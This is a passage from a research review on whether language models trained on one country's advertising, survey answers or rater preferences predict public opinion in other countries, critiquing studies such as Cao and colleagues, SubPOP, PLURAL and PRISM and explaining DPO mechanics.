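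The paper claims that its models beat others trained on curated public opinion data. None of the models in its table was trained on surveys, however. The culturally trained ones come from *CultureBank*, whose researchers fine-tuned models on about 9,400 short descriptions of customs. The table also includes Vicuna, a Llama model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations. Comparing these with the corresponding chat models is revealing:

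| Fine-tuning data | Model | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ads | Llama 2 7B | +2.25 | +3.09 |
| Descriptions of customs | Llama 2 7B | −1.24 | +1.80 |
| ChatGPT conversations (Vicuna) | Llama 7B | −8.55 | +1.34 |
| American ads | Llama 2 13B | +5.15 | +3.28 |
| ChatGPT conversations (Vicuna) | Llama 13B | −0.85 | +2.96 |
| Descriptions of customs | Mixtral 8x7B | −9.70 | +2.30 |

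Every model in this table has a higher global score than its chat counterpart, including those that match Americans less well. So a model can improve on global questions without improving on American ones. Training on the ads seems to have helped with American opinion in a way that training on the other data did not. For global opinion, the ads seem to be one of several kinds of training data that help.

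Vicuna is the most important comparison because ALPHA's training data included the same kind of conversations. Vicuna was trained without any ads, but its advantage over the chat model is nine-tenths the size of ALPHA's at 13B and a little under half at 7B. The comparison is imperfect because Vicuna's developers started from the base model, not the chat version. Training the same chat model on the conversations alone would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report one.

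It is unclear why such different data all help. They may make an overconfident model spread its answers across more options, which can raise scores for most countries. *CultureBank* computed its GlobalOpinionQA scores from token probabilities, which are especially sensitive to this spread. But overconfidence is unlikely to be the full explanation, because chat training usually makes models more certain, yet the 13B chat model scored slightly higher on GlobalOpinionQA than the base model.

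The models also needed little data, which suggests that they were learning something fairly simple. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained the 13B model on just 50,000 transsuasion samples, its OpinionQA-XL score rose from 81.18 to 84.82. The full dataset, about a thousand times larger, raised it only to 85.76. With 50,000 samples of audience prediction, the model scored 68.39 on the Indian labels in CultureNLI, higher than the 66.44 it scored with all the data.

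### The "cosmopolitan" explanation

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the global gain "likely arises from the cosmopolitan composition of US online audiences". Americans have roots in many countries and hold diverse views, so their behaviour could contain traces of many cultures. *Align Via Actions* gives a slightly different explanation, which is that the opinions of different groups are correlated, so learning about one group is informative about similar groups.

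The first explanation is doubtful because the training data identify people only by state, age and gender, not by ethnicity, religion or country of birth. A model could learn about Mexican or Indian culture from them only indirectly, for example from the ads that do well in states with many immigrants. It would need to learn how states differ, and there is direct evidence that it didn't. *Align Via Actions* asked models to name the state where an ad did best. The trained Llama 2 models were right 5.9 to 8.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 to 11.0 per cent for the untrained chat models. Training did improve accuracy on gender, from 45–57 per cent to 59–63 per cent, and slightly on age.

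Another experiment in the same paper runs a similar test to one for own-country advantage, but between regions of the United States. The researchers trained a model on ads from three of the four regions at a time, always with 7.5 million samples, and measured how well it matched opinion in each region. If the model learned about particular places, leaving out ads from the West, for example, should lower its score most for the West.

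| Left out of training | Northeast | Midwest | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.853 |
| Northeast | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| South | 0.837 | 0.835 | 0.836 | 0.833 |
| Midwest | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.820 |
| West | 0.810 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.804 |

Leaving out a region's data lowered all four scores by nearly the same amount. Without western data, the score for the West fell by 0.046 and the score for the South by 0.049. The researchers conclude that western data matter most for American opinion overall, but the model evidently learned very little that was specific to the West. American regions already have similar opinions, so the experiment could not have shown a large regional effect. The result is equally consistent with correlated opinions and with a general improvement at answering survey questions.

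If the cosmopolitan explanation were right, gains should also be larger for countries with many emigrants in the United States, such as Mexico, India and the Philippines, than for countries with few. Checking this would require scores for each country.

### What kind of transfer this is

The results support only one of the four claims that "transfer" can stand for, which is that scores rise after training, and they support it only for an average across countries. The paper doesn't compare the trained models' scores of 86 to 88 with any simple predictor, not even the American survey results already in the GlobalOpinionQA file, so it is unclear whether they are high.

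The paper doesn't report scores by country either, although Durmus and colleagues published a map of such scores for their own model on the same questions. The nearest substitute is skew, which measures how unevenly a model matches different countries (lower is better). Skew fell for the three Llama 2 models, from 2.2 to 1.43 at 7B, from 1.96 to 1.49 at 13B and from 2.2 to 1.67 at 70B. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests the improvement was not limited to the countries the models already matched best. But skew rose from 1.59 to 1.89 for Llama 3 8B, so some countries must have gained more than others, and some may have lost.

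There is also no control that swaps one country's name for another in the prompt. The researchers describe prompts that name American groups but none that name a country, so the global scores probably come from the models' default answers. If so, there was no country name to swap, and the scores can't show whether the models capture any differences between countries.

*Align Via Actions* acknowledges that English-language ads from one company are a limited source and announces a larger dataset of 500 million ads from more than 50 countries in 20 languages. With such data, researchers could train separate models on Indian, Brazilian and American ads and test whether each one best matches opinions in its own country.

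## Training on survey answers and testing on countries left out

Bhattacharyya and colleagues looked for opinion in advertising data, which reflect it indirectly at best. Surveys measure opinion directly and allow a cleaner test of transfer. A researcher can fine-tune a model on answers from some countries, then compare its predictions for countries left out of training with the real answers from those countries.

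Cao and colleagues ran the fullest test of this kind, using the latest wave of the World Values Survey. They trained on 46 countries, including the United States, China and Iraq, and left out 17. Those 17 form two overlapping groups. One has eight African countries, and the other has eleven countries they call medium-GDP, including Malaysia, Greece, Peru and New Zealand. Nigeria and Morocco are in both.

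The researchers also split the questions by topic. The models trained on 150 questions about matters such as social values, trust, corruption and migration. Another 61 questions, all about politics, appeared only in the tests. This split let the researchers test the models on familiar questions in new countries, new questions in familiar countries, and new questions in new countries.

### How the training works

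Each training example is one question in one country. The prompt names the country, asks how someone from there would answer, and lists the options. The model assigns first-token probabilities to the option letters, and training moves those probabilities towards the country's real shares. The quantity it reduces is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the real share of an option, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the options.

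This measure is very sensitive to overconfidence. Suppose a country splits evenly between two options. A model that gives them 60 and 40 per cent has a loss of 0.02 (with natural logarithms), while a model that gives them 99 and 1 per cent has a loss of 1.61. Preference-tuned models are often overconfident in this second way, so this training strongly pushes them to spread probability more widely across the options.

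Cao and colleagues trained seven models on 6,841 examples: two sizes of Vicuna, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, and three sizes of Qwen that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. They scored the predictions as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also ran the swapped-country control, in which the prompt names a random country. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

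| Test set | Untrained | Trained, random country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |
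| Average | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

Training clearly helped with countries the model had not trained on. With Africa left out, the training set still included some similar countries, such as Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon. Liu and colleagues found that Jordanians hold similar opinions to Egyptians and Libyans. But the training set had no country south of the Sahara, and the model still did well there on familiar questions. It picked the most popular answer almost 80 per cent of the time in Ethiopia and Nigeria, its best results among the African countries.

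### How much depends on the country

Training raised the average score by 0.210, from 0.613 to 0.823. With a random country in the prompt, the score still rose by 0.173, to 0.786, so about four fifths of the gain does not depend on naming the right country. The remaining 0.037 is the benefit of naming the right country after training. It slightly overstates what training taught the model about countries, because naming the right country already raised the untrained model's score by 0.014.

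The paper's text reports that naming a random country lowers the trained models' scores by 16.7 per cent on average and the untrained models' scores by 3.7 per cent, but its table of results gives drops of about 3 per cent and 0.7 per cent.

The four-fifths figure is also specific to one model:

| Model | Untrained | Trained, random country | Trained, right country | Share of gain that remains with a random country |
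|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 68% |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 82% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 | 90% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 70% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 79% |

The models' scores vary widely before training, but afterward they all fall between 0.786 and 0.796 with a random country named. Training seems to bring the models to about the same general competence at answering surveys. Those that started lowest gained the most from this, so the country accounts for a smaller share of their improvement. The gap between scores with the right country and a random one is a steadier measure, averaging 0.005 before training and 0.026 after.

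A gap of 0.026 may be more meaningful than it looks, because even large differences in opinion change the score only modestly. A perfect model's score would fall by only 0.15 if the prompt swapped the imaginary countries A and B from the first section, and most real countries probably differ less than those two. To judge the gap, it would help to know how much the score falls when a country's real answers are replaced with those of another country chosen at random. The control can also overstate the benefit of the correct country name, since a wrong name may mislead a model, as the prompts of Lyu and colleagues suggest.

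The models' predictions differed less between countries than the real answers did, both before and after training. Llama 3 8B Instruct's predictions varied less between countries after training than before.

Cao and colleagues also shuffled the answer options for the trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and describe the effect as small. But the model's average score fell to 0.782, slightly below the 0.786 it got when the prompt named a random country. The order of the options apparently affected its score about as much as the country did. It must have learned, in part, where on a list people's answers tend to fall.

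### Missing baselines

The paper does not show whether the trained models beat simple predictors. On familiar questions, the obvious comparison is the average answer of the 46 training countries, but the reported score for that average is implausibly low, as noted earlier. On new questions, the baseline is instead what the paper calls a uniform random distribution, and its reported score of 0.36 for the training countries is even stranger. If that distribution gives each option an equal share, it should score at least 0.45 on a four-option question, even for a country where everyone chose the same option.

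A second baseline copies the answers from the most similar training question and country. On familiar questions it should return another country's real answers to the same question, but it scores only 0.52 to 0.54. Both baselines probably contain errors, so the models' large lead over them means little.

A stronger baseline can shrink such a lead considerably. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a survey model on 278 new questions, nearly all from survey families that the model had seen in training. Its error, measured as total variation distance, was 0.045, against 0.051 for a demographic model and 0.056 for using the national figure. The 12 per cent improvement over the demographic model is real but modest. On survey releases that came out after its base model, most of which repeated old questions, carrying forward the last known gap was more accurate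 than the model. Although the test covers new questions rather than new countries, the same kind of baseline would have been useful to Cao and colleagues.

### Why new questions were harder than new countries

Llama 3 8B Instruct did about as well on countries left out of training as on the training countries. Its scores on new questions were 0.777 for the training countries and 0.783 and 0.784 for the two left-out groups. The untrained model had scored almost the same on all three sets, so they seem to be about equally difficult. Training on a country's answers to 150 questions therefore gave the model no visible advantage in predicting that country's answers to other questions.

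Performance fell by about 0.10 on new questions, probably because answers vary more from question to question than from country to country. The World Values Survey asks how important family is in people's lives, and respondents broadly agree. A model trained on answers to that question from 46 countries can make a good guess about Kenya without any information about Kenya. For a question missing from its training data, such as one about signing petitions, it has no answers from other countries to draw on, and knowing that the respondents are Kenyan only partly makes up for that. The test was also demanding because every new question was about politics, a topic the training questions did not cover.

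Using the right country name also helped less on new questions. In left-out countries, the gain was 0.055 to 0.057 on familiar questions and 0.020 to 0.032 on new ones.

Cao and colleagues report that new questions were harder for every model, but their table supports this only for the Vicuna and Llama models. In left-out countries, the three Qwen models scored higher on new questions than on familiar ones in five of six comparisons. Cao and colleagues don't explain the difference. The Qwen models may behave differently, or the table's columns may be in a different order for them.

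Cao and colleagues also tested two of the trained models on Pew's Global Attitudes questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved from 0.617 to 0.767 on ten of the training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 on the eleven medium-GDP countries left out of training. In the left-out countries, it chose the most popular answer 57 per cent of the time, up from 45 per cent. Vicuna 7B gained only about 0.04 on each set. Training therefore helped on another survey too, and helped almost as much in the left-out countries as in the training countries. However, the researchers did not repeat the swapped-country control on Pew, so the similar gains could also reflect a general improvement at answering surveys.

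None of this shows what would happen if all the training data came from one country, which would be a much harder test for two reasons. The model would see only one set of answers to each question, so it couldn't learn which questions divide countries. It also wouldn't need the country's name to fit the training data, because the name would never change. A model trained on 46 countries does need the name, because the same question has 46 different correct answers and nothing else distinguishes them.

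### Training on American surveys

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tried one-country training on a large scale with American data. Their paper, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, introduced SubPOP, a set of 70,000 pairs that each match an American group with its answers to one question. The 3,229 training questions come from Pew's American Trends Panel, and the 22 groups include people living in the South and people who did not finish high school. The training reduces the same KL divergence that Cao and colleagues used.

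Unlike Cao and colleagues, they report both a credible floor and a credible ceiling for the error, measured in Wasserstein distance (lower is better). On OpinionQA, predicting equal shares for every answer gave an error of 0.178. Two samples of the same human respondents differed by 0.031, and no model can be expected to do much better than that. Llama 2 7B had an error of 0.173 before training, hardly better than equal shares, and 0.106 after. For Llama 3 70B, training lowered the error from 0.138 to 0.094.

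Suh and colleagues also found gains on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, so the improvement was not limited to Pew's way of asking questions. The error of Llama 2 7B fell from 0.206 to 0.121 on these questions, and that of Llama 3 70B fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Across the four models and two test sets, training cut the error by 32 to 42 per cent compared with the best prompting method.

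The models also did well on groups they had not been trained on. Training closed 44.7 per cent of the gap between Llama 2 7B's original error and the human floor for age groups it had not trained on, compared with 46.7 per cent for the groups it had. But the new American groups overlapped with the training groups in a way that Kenyans would not. Some people aged 18 to 29 live in the South or hold college degrees, so their answers were already part of the training distributions for those groups.

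Suh and colleagues then tested whether the group named in the prompt affected the model's predictions. They compared each education group's real answers with the predictions the model made when the prompt named another education group. If the model uses the name, the error should grow with the gap in education between the two groups, as the difference between their real answers does. The untrained model did not show this pattern, but the trained one did, even though its training data covered only two of the six education groups. This is a more informative version of the swapped-country control because it shows that the model has learned how the groups are ordered, not just that they differ.

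A model can learn from one country's surveys how groups within that country differ. Whether this helps it predict opinions in other countries is still an open question. Suh and colleagues describe their work as focused on US surveys, and both of their test sets are American.

Some of what these models learn is probably general. Suh and colleagues found that training on a quarter of the data gave 72 to 78 per cent of the improvement from training on all of it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports an experiment in which models trained on one topic from the American Trends Panel were tested on the others. Training on any topic improved the match on almost every other one. Training on questions about COVID, for instance, was among the most helpful for questions about trust. Those two topics are plausibly related, but improvement on almost every pair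 suggests that the models also learned something that has little to do with the subject.

In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on 12 examples about American culture improved two models' scores on tests of knowledge about Arab cultures, and by more than 12 examples about Indonesian culture did. The researchers judged that seven of the American examples either did not conflict with Arab values or were not specific to the United States. The gains were clearer on multiple-choice questions than on text completion, so the examples may have partly taught the models how to handle multiple choice.

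### Separate models for separate countries

A few studies train one model per country, which comes closer to testing whether one country's data predicts opinions in others. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained separate adapters (small sets of added weights) on World Values Survey data from ten cultures, including those of the United States, China, Bangladesh and Turkey. They then tested each adapter on all ten cultures, so readers can check for an own-country advantage.

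The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B showed little sign that adapters work best for the culture they were trained on. On average, a culture's own adapter scored only 76 per cent as well as the best adapter for that culture. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 92 per cent, but a high figure on this measure is hard to interpret because ten identical adapters would score 100 per cent.

In these tests, models judged whether a sentence was offensive, so the results are at best indirect evidence about opinion. But they show how a model can improve without learning about a culture. Training reduced the share of the Llama model's replies that were invalid, for example because they did not answer the question, from 21 to 11 per cent. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that training on the survey made models better at following instructions but not necessarily at understanding cultural values.

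Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, also trained a separate model for each country. Their source, the Integrated Values Survey, covers 92 countries, but they released data for 20 and report trained models for five: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. For each country they took 100 respondents and had language models turn each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the respondent would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. They then used these pairs of replies for preference tuning.

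The test compared the trained models' advice with each country's profile in GLOBE, a study of managers in 62 societies that describes cultures along nine dimensions. A language model rated the advice on the same dimensions. The average error fell by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). When 104 people from India, Brazil and Japan saw replies from a trained and an untrained model side by side, they had an estimated 66 per cent chance of choosing the trained model's reply as more typical of their country.

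However, the study reports each model's results only for the country it was trained on, so it doesn't show how well a model does on a country absent from training, even though the source survey covers 92 countries. The models might have done fairly well on one another's countries, because they were much more alike than the countries were, preserving only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' profiles. A model trained on Indian answers may have moved towards Japan's profile almost as much as the model trained on Japanese answers did.

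One comparison in the paper supports this suspicion. Agarwal and colleagues built a second Indian dataset by the same method, using invented personas instead of survey answers. Training on it reduced the error by 7.0 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for the same amount of survey-based data. So more than a third of the improvement was possible without any Indian survey answers.

### Predicting a country with little or no data from it

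*Knowledge of Cultural Moral Norms in Large Language Models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) was an early attempt to predict opinions in countries left out of training. Ramezani and Xu fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on moral questions from the World Values Survey and Pew, and one of their data splits held out whole countries. Fine-tuning improved the model's predictions across countries but made its estimates of English-language moral norms less accurate. The global average can therefore improve even when predictions get worse for the culture the model originally matched best.

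*Group Preference Optimization* adds a small separate network to a language model. During training, the network receives a group's answers to some questions and learns to predict that group's answers to others. Once trained on several groups, it can do this for a new group without further training. Across 14 countries in GlobalOpinionQA, the method beat the best rival by 8.4 per cent on average. But it needs sample answers from the new country, so it is more useful for extending a short survey than for replacing one.

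*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used no opinion data for training. Its method picks characteristics that seem relevant to a question, such as age, religion and education, and uses public statistics to list the groups that make up a country. A language model then writes several points of view for each group. A second model answers the question from each point of view, and the method averages the answers.

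The method does not train on any country's opinions, so every country is in effect left out. Wu and colleagues tested it on 131 countries in GlobalOpinionQA. Depending on the model, the average Jensen–Shannon distance (lower is better) was 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for a prompt that only named the country. The method also did better than the others tested in both richer and poorer countries.

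It is less clear that knowledge of the countries explains this. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, which is strange if the method is reconstructing a real population. On GlobalOpinionQA, generating only one point of view per group hurt performance more than any other change. Averaging many answers smooths the distribution, which alone should help an overconfident model. Wu and colleagues argue against this explanation because the extra probability mostly went to options that real people chose. A control that swaps the countries would help separate the two explanations.

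Wu and colleagues also compared their method with the one Cao and colleagues developed, which they retrained on about a third of the questions in GlobalOpinionQA. The retrained version won on only one of four models. On Qwen 2.5 7B its error was 0.54, worse than the 0.39 from naming the country in a prompt. This suggests that training on survey answers doesn't always help, but the comparison may not be fair. Wu and colleagues read their probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which exaggerates a model's preferences and would turn a 60/40 split into about 98/2. If they did the same for the retrained models, they undid much of what the training was meant to achieve. They also split the data by question, so the same countries appeared in training and testing.

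### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train a model on one country's survey answers and measure how well it predicts answers in many others. No published study appears to do this, although several come close. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) describes a method developed on American surveys and tested on World Values Survey data from the United States, Great Britain and Hong Kong. But Wu and colleagues explain that the method fits new weights to each country's own answers, so the study tests whether the method works in other countries, not whether a model trained on American answers predicts opinions there. *Zhyper* (2025) reports GlobalOpinionQA results separately for countries in and out of its training data and describes both sets of results as competitive with strong baselines, but its training data came from more than one country.

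The World Values Survey would suit the missing experiment because its questions are the same in every country. Researchers could train one model only on American answers and others only on answers from Egypt, Japan or Brazil, using the same questions and the same number of examples for each. They would then test each model on the other countries, with questions none of the models had seen. Breaking each country's answers down by group, as SubPOP does, would provide enough training data.

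Several comparisons would be needed to interpret the results:

- A model trained on the same questions with the answers randomly reassigned between them would show how much improvement comes from learning the format and spreading probability more widely.
- The source country's real answers to the test questions would serve as the baseline to beat in every other country.
- Prompts with the right country, a random country and no country would show whether the model still uses the name after training on only one.

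Equal gains across all countries would suggest that the models had learned a general skill at answering surveys. If the model trained on American answers instead improved most on Canada, and the one trained on Egyptian answers improved most on Jordan, the better explanation would be that people in similar countries hold similar opinions.

*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) separates three tests that are easy to confuse: new topics in familiar populations, familiar topics in new countries, and new topics in new countries. *The Culture Within* (2026) trains on records of cultural norms and holds out eight countries, including Egypt, India and Japan. It also excludes these countries when choosing which version of the model to use, because researchers could otherwise pick a version that happens to suit the test countries.

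The experiment should also report how much the predicted answers vary within each country, since predictions from the most accurate survey-trained model in Ziaei's study had only half the spread of human answers. A rough first version would take little work because Suh and colleagues have released their data and code. Anyone could train a model on SubPOP and score it country by country on GlobalOpinionQA.

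## Training on feedback from raters in one country

Chat models usually learn from people through preference tuning, in which raters compare replies, rather than from survey answers. Nobody asks the raters for their views on abortion or immigration, but their opinions could still influence the model, because people judge advice partly by whether they agree with it.

### How a comparison can carry an opinion

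Suppose a user asks whether to take a job far from their ageing parents. One reply stresses the user's career, and another stresses the duty to stay close. A rater who believes that children should look after their parents will probably find the second reply more helpful. If most raters come from a country where people put careers first, they will prefer the first reply more often, and the model will learn to give similar advice. This may also change its answers to survey questions about duties to parents.

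Many developers do this training by direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. The method assumes that every reply has a hidden reward, r, and that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which only the difference between the two rewards matters. If both replies give the same advice about parents, the value that raters place on that advice cancels out and can't be inferred from their choice.

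In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict raters' choices. They then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips the reward model. For each comparison, it reduces the loss

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the reply the rater preferred, and y_l is the one the rater rejected. π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, and π_ref is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, and a larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

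The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start of training. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. Training adjusts the model most on the pairs that it still ranks in the wrong order.

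The formula has no term for who the rater was, so it treats all raters as if they shared one set of rewards. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer the career reply. The two rewards then differ by log(70/30), or about 0.85. Under this objective, the ideal model multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If the two replies started out equally probable and β is 1, the trained model will produce them 70/30, matching the raters' split. If β is 0.1, a common setting, it will produce the majority's reply nearly 4,800 times as often as the other.

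Real training usually stops well short of that ideal. But preference tuning can evidently teach a model the raters' majority view without teaching it how much they disagree, so it could move the model towards American opinion and still lower its alignment score for the United States.

### A model with North American raters

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues tested an Anthropic model whose raters were mainly North American. Its default answers best matched opinion in the United States and other mostly Western countries, which is consistent with the idea that raters pass on their opinions. Translating the questions into Russian didn't bring the answers closer to Russian opinion than to American opinion.

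However, the model was also trained on mostly English text, which could produce the same pattern on its own. Durmus and colleagues name both as likely causes. They also varied the amount of RLHF training and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. If the raters were the main source of the resemblance, more training on their judgements should have strengthened it, unless most of the effect came early in training. They report this finding only in a footnote, without figures. The model was also trained on written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, and these may have counteracted the raters' influence.

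The model's answers matched American opinion best, but the match was still poor. On a question that offered a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, whereas 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. Preference tuning can exaggerate a majority view in this way, although the written principles could also explain the result.

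Steered answers could also overshoot. By default, the model gave a probability of 0.8 per cent to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. Asking the model how a Russian would answer raised that to 73.9 per cent. In reality, about 31 per cent of both Russians and Americans gave that answer.

### Before and after chat training

A better test compares the same model before and after post-training. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, did this with nine open models. Two were base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and four were chat models built on them: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 DPO, Starling and Zephyr. The other three were intermediate versions of the chat models, after training on example replies (supervised fine-tuning) but before preference tuning. The study had no intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat because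 Meta had not released one.

Because GlobalOpinionQA covers countries unevenly, the researchers picked one well-covered country from each of seven regions and kept the 245 questions with answers from all seven. They scored each model's default answers against each country, then subtracted each other country's score from the American score. The table gives this American lead for Llama 2, in percentage points.

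| Compared with | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |

The American lead over Germany, Australia and Brazil changed little. The other chat models showed similar trends, and all of them switched from matching Nigeria better than the United States to matching the United States better.

In these figures, the United States gained relative to three countries, but the models didn't necessarily get worse at matching Nigerians, since both scores may have risen. Part of the shift may also have little to do with opinions. Ryan and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models often spread these almost equally, which makes them match evenly divided populations better. If Nigerians were more divided than Americans on these questions,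 the base models would have matched them better for that reason alone, and the advantage would disappear once training made the models more certain. Comparing an equal split across the answer options with each country's responses would have shown how much this matters.

Most of the feedback came from a machine, which is the larger problem if the question is about raters. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the replies used to tune Tülu, Starling and Zephyr. Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human raters, and Meta kept that dataset private. Much of the supervised fine-tuning data was also machine-written. GPT-4 had itself gone through preference tuning, so its judgements may indirectly pass on human raters' opinions. But the study can't separate that effect from anything else that chat training has in common across companies. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they worked with released models and could not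 change one part of the training at a time.

They also tested whether the reward model used to train Starling favoured some countries over others. They collected 554 questions from the discussion site Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the model score the same answer with each of 181 countries filled in. It ranked only Morocco above the United States. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup poll of how favourably Americans viewed about 20 countries, and of 0.85 with a 2023 poll.

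Yet the ranking of countries by Starling, the tuned model, bore little relation to the reward model's and closely resembled those of the other models built on Mistral 7B. This is probably because questions of this kind rarely came up during tuning. A reward model can influence a language model only through the replies it scores, so its preferences on other subjects may have no effect. Likewise, human raters' views on a subject should affect the model only if some pair of replies differs on that subject, or on something the model connects with it.

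### Models from different countries

If companies mostly use raters and staff from their own region, their models should move in different directions during post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026) tested this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, using base and chat models from three Western and four Chinese companies. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and their order, and also asked which country had acted less justifiably. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models usually switched their choice when the question was reversed.

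In six of the seven pairs, post-training shifted the model in the direction the paper associates with its developer, against China for the Western companies and towards it for three of the Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from a roughly neutral base model to a chat model that favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Among invented countries, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and disfavoured the English-sounding "Bretherland", while the model from the French company Mistral did the opposite.

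Six out of seven is weak evidence, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven one time in eight. A test that also takes the size of the shifts into account gives a lower probability, 0.032. But the individual cases are shakier than the count suggests:

- Qwen was the only Chinese model that clearly favoured China after post-training. Baichuan's was indistinguishable from neutral, Zhipu's GLM was very slightly against China, and 01.AI's Yi had moved further against it.
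- GLM counts towards the six because its base model was strongly against China. That base model behaved so unlike the others that it may already have had some post-training.
- Mistral's base model put almost none of its probability on the two answer letters, so its starting point is uncertain. In English, the chat version disfavoured France, its developer's own country. It favoured France only when the prompt was in French.

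Qwen's choices also showed almost no preference for China when it had to explain its reasoning first, although the probabilities still leaned somewhat towards China.

Despite the paper's title, the study has no information about the humans involved, including where the companies' raters lived. Bladon and Bent say they can't tell whether supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or safety training caused the shifts. A company might also train its model to handle certain political subjects in a particular way, regardless of raters' opinions.

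A model can also sympathize with a country without sharing its people's opinions. It could side with China in every border dispute and still answer questions about family or religion differently from most Chinese people. Models don't reliably match their home populations on surveys. Liu and colleagues found no special match between DeepSeek-R1 and China. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models with World Values Survey answers from three countries and found that none came closest to the population of its own country. The paper attributes two models' relatively good match with China to the shape of the Chinese answers, which is easier for models to reproduce.

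### Changing only the raters

To isolate the raters' influence, researchers need to train the same model on ratings from different countries. The main source of such ratings is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, had with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four models' replies to the first prompt in each conversation, and scored each reply on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". Some conversations were about whatever the participant liked, some about their values, and some about subjects that people in their community would disagree on. All participants used English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

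PRISM supports the first step of the argument, that raters in different places prefer different replies. A Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than in the overall ranking of 21 models, while a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. Some of this is noise, because rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a good deal. Participants from different regions also raised different subjects. Americans asked about abortion more often than people everywhere else, for instance, so a model that handles abortion badly would fall further in the American ranking.

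Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone, and found that the group's makeup affected who was satisfied with the choice. When 100 white Americans chose, the average American was at least as satisfied as when a representative group of 100 chose, but Americans who weren't white were less satisfied. The groups only chose among finished models, though, and tuning a model on their ratings might pass on more or less of their preferences.

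One small experiment tuned separate models on PRISM ratings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. It used only the open-topic conversations, to see whether raters pass on their political opinions by expressing everyday ones. Each model learned by DPO from about 600 pairs of replies, then answered GlobalOpinionQA questions. No model was reliably better at predicting opinion in its own raters' country. All four scored about 0.74 for the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico. The British-trained model scored 0.002 higher than the Chilean-trained one on Chilean opinion.

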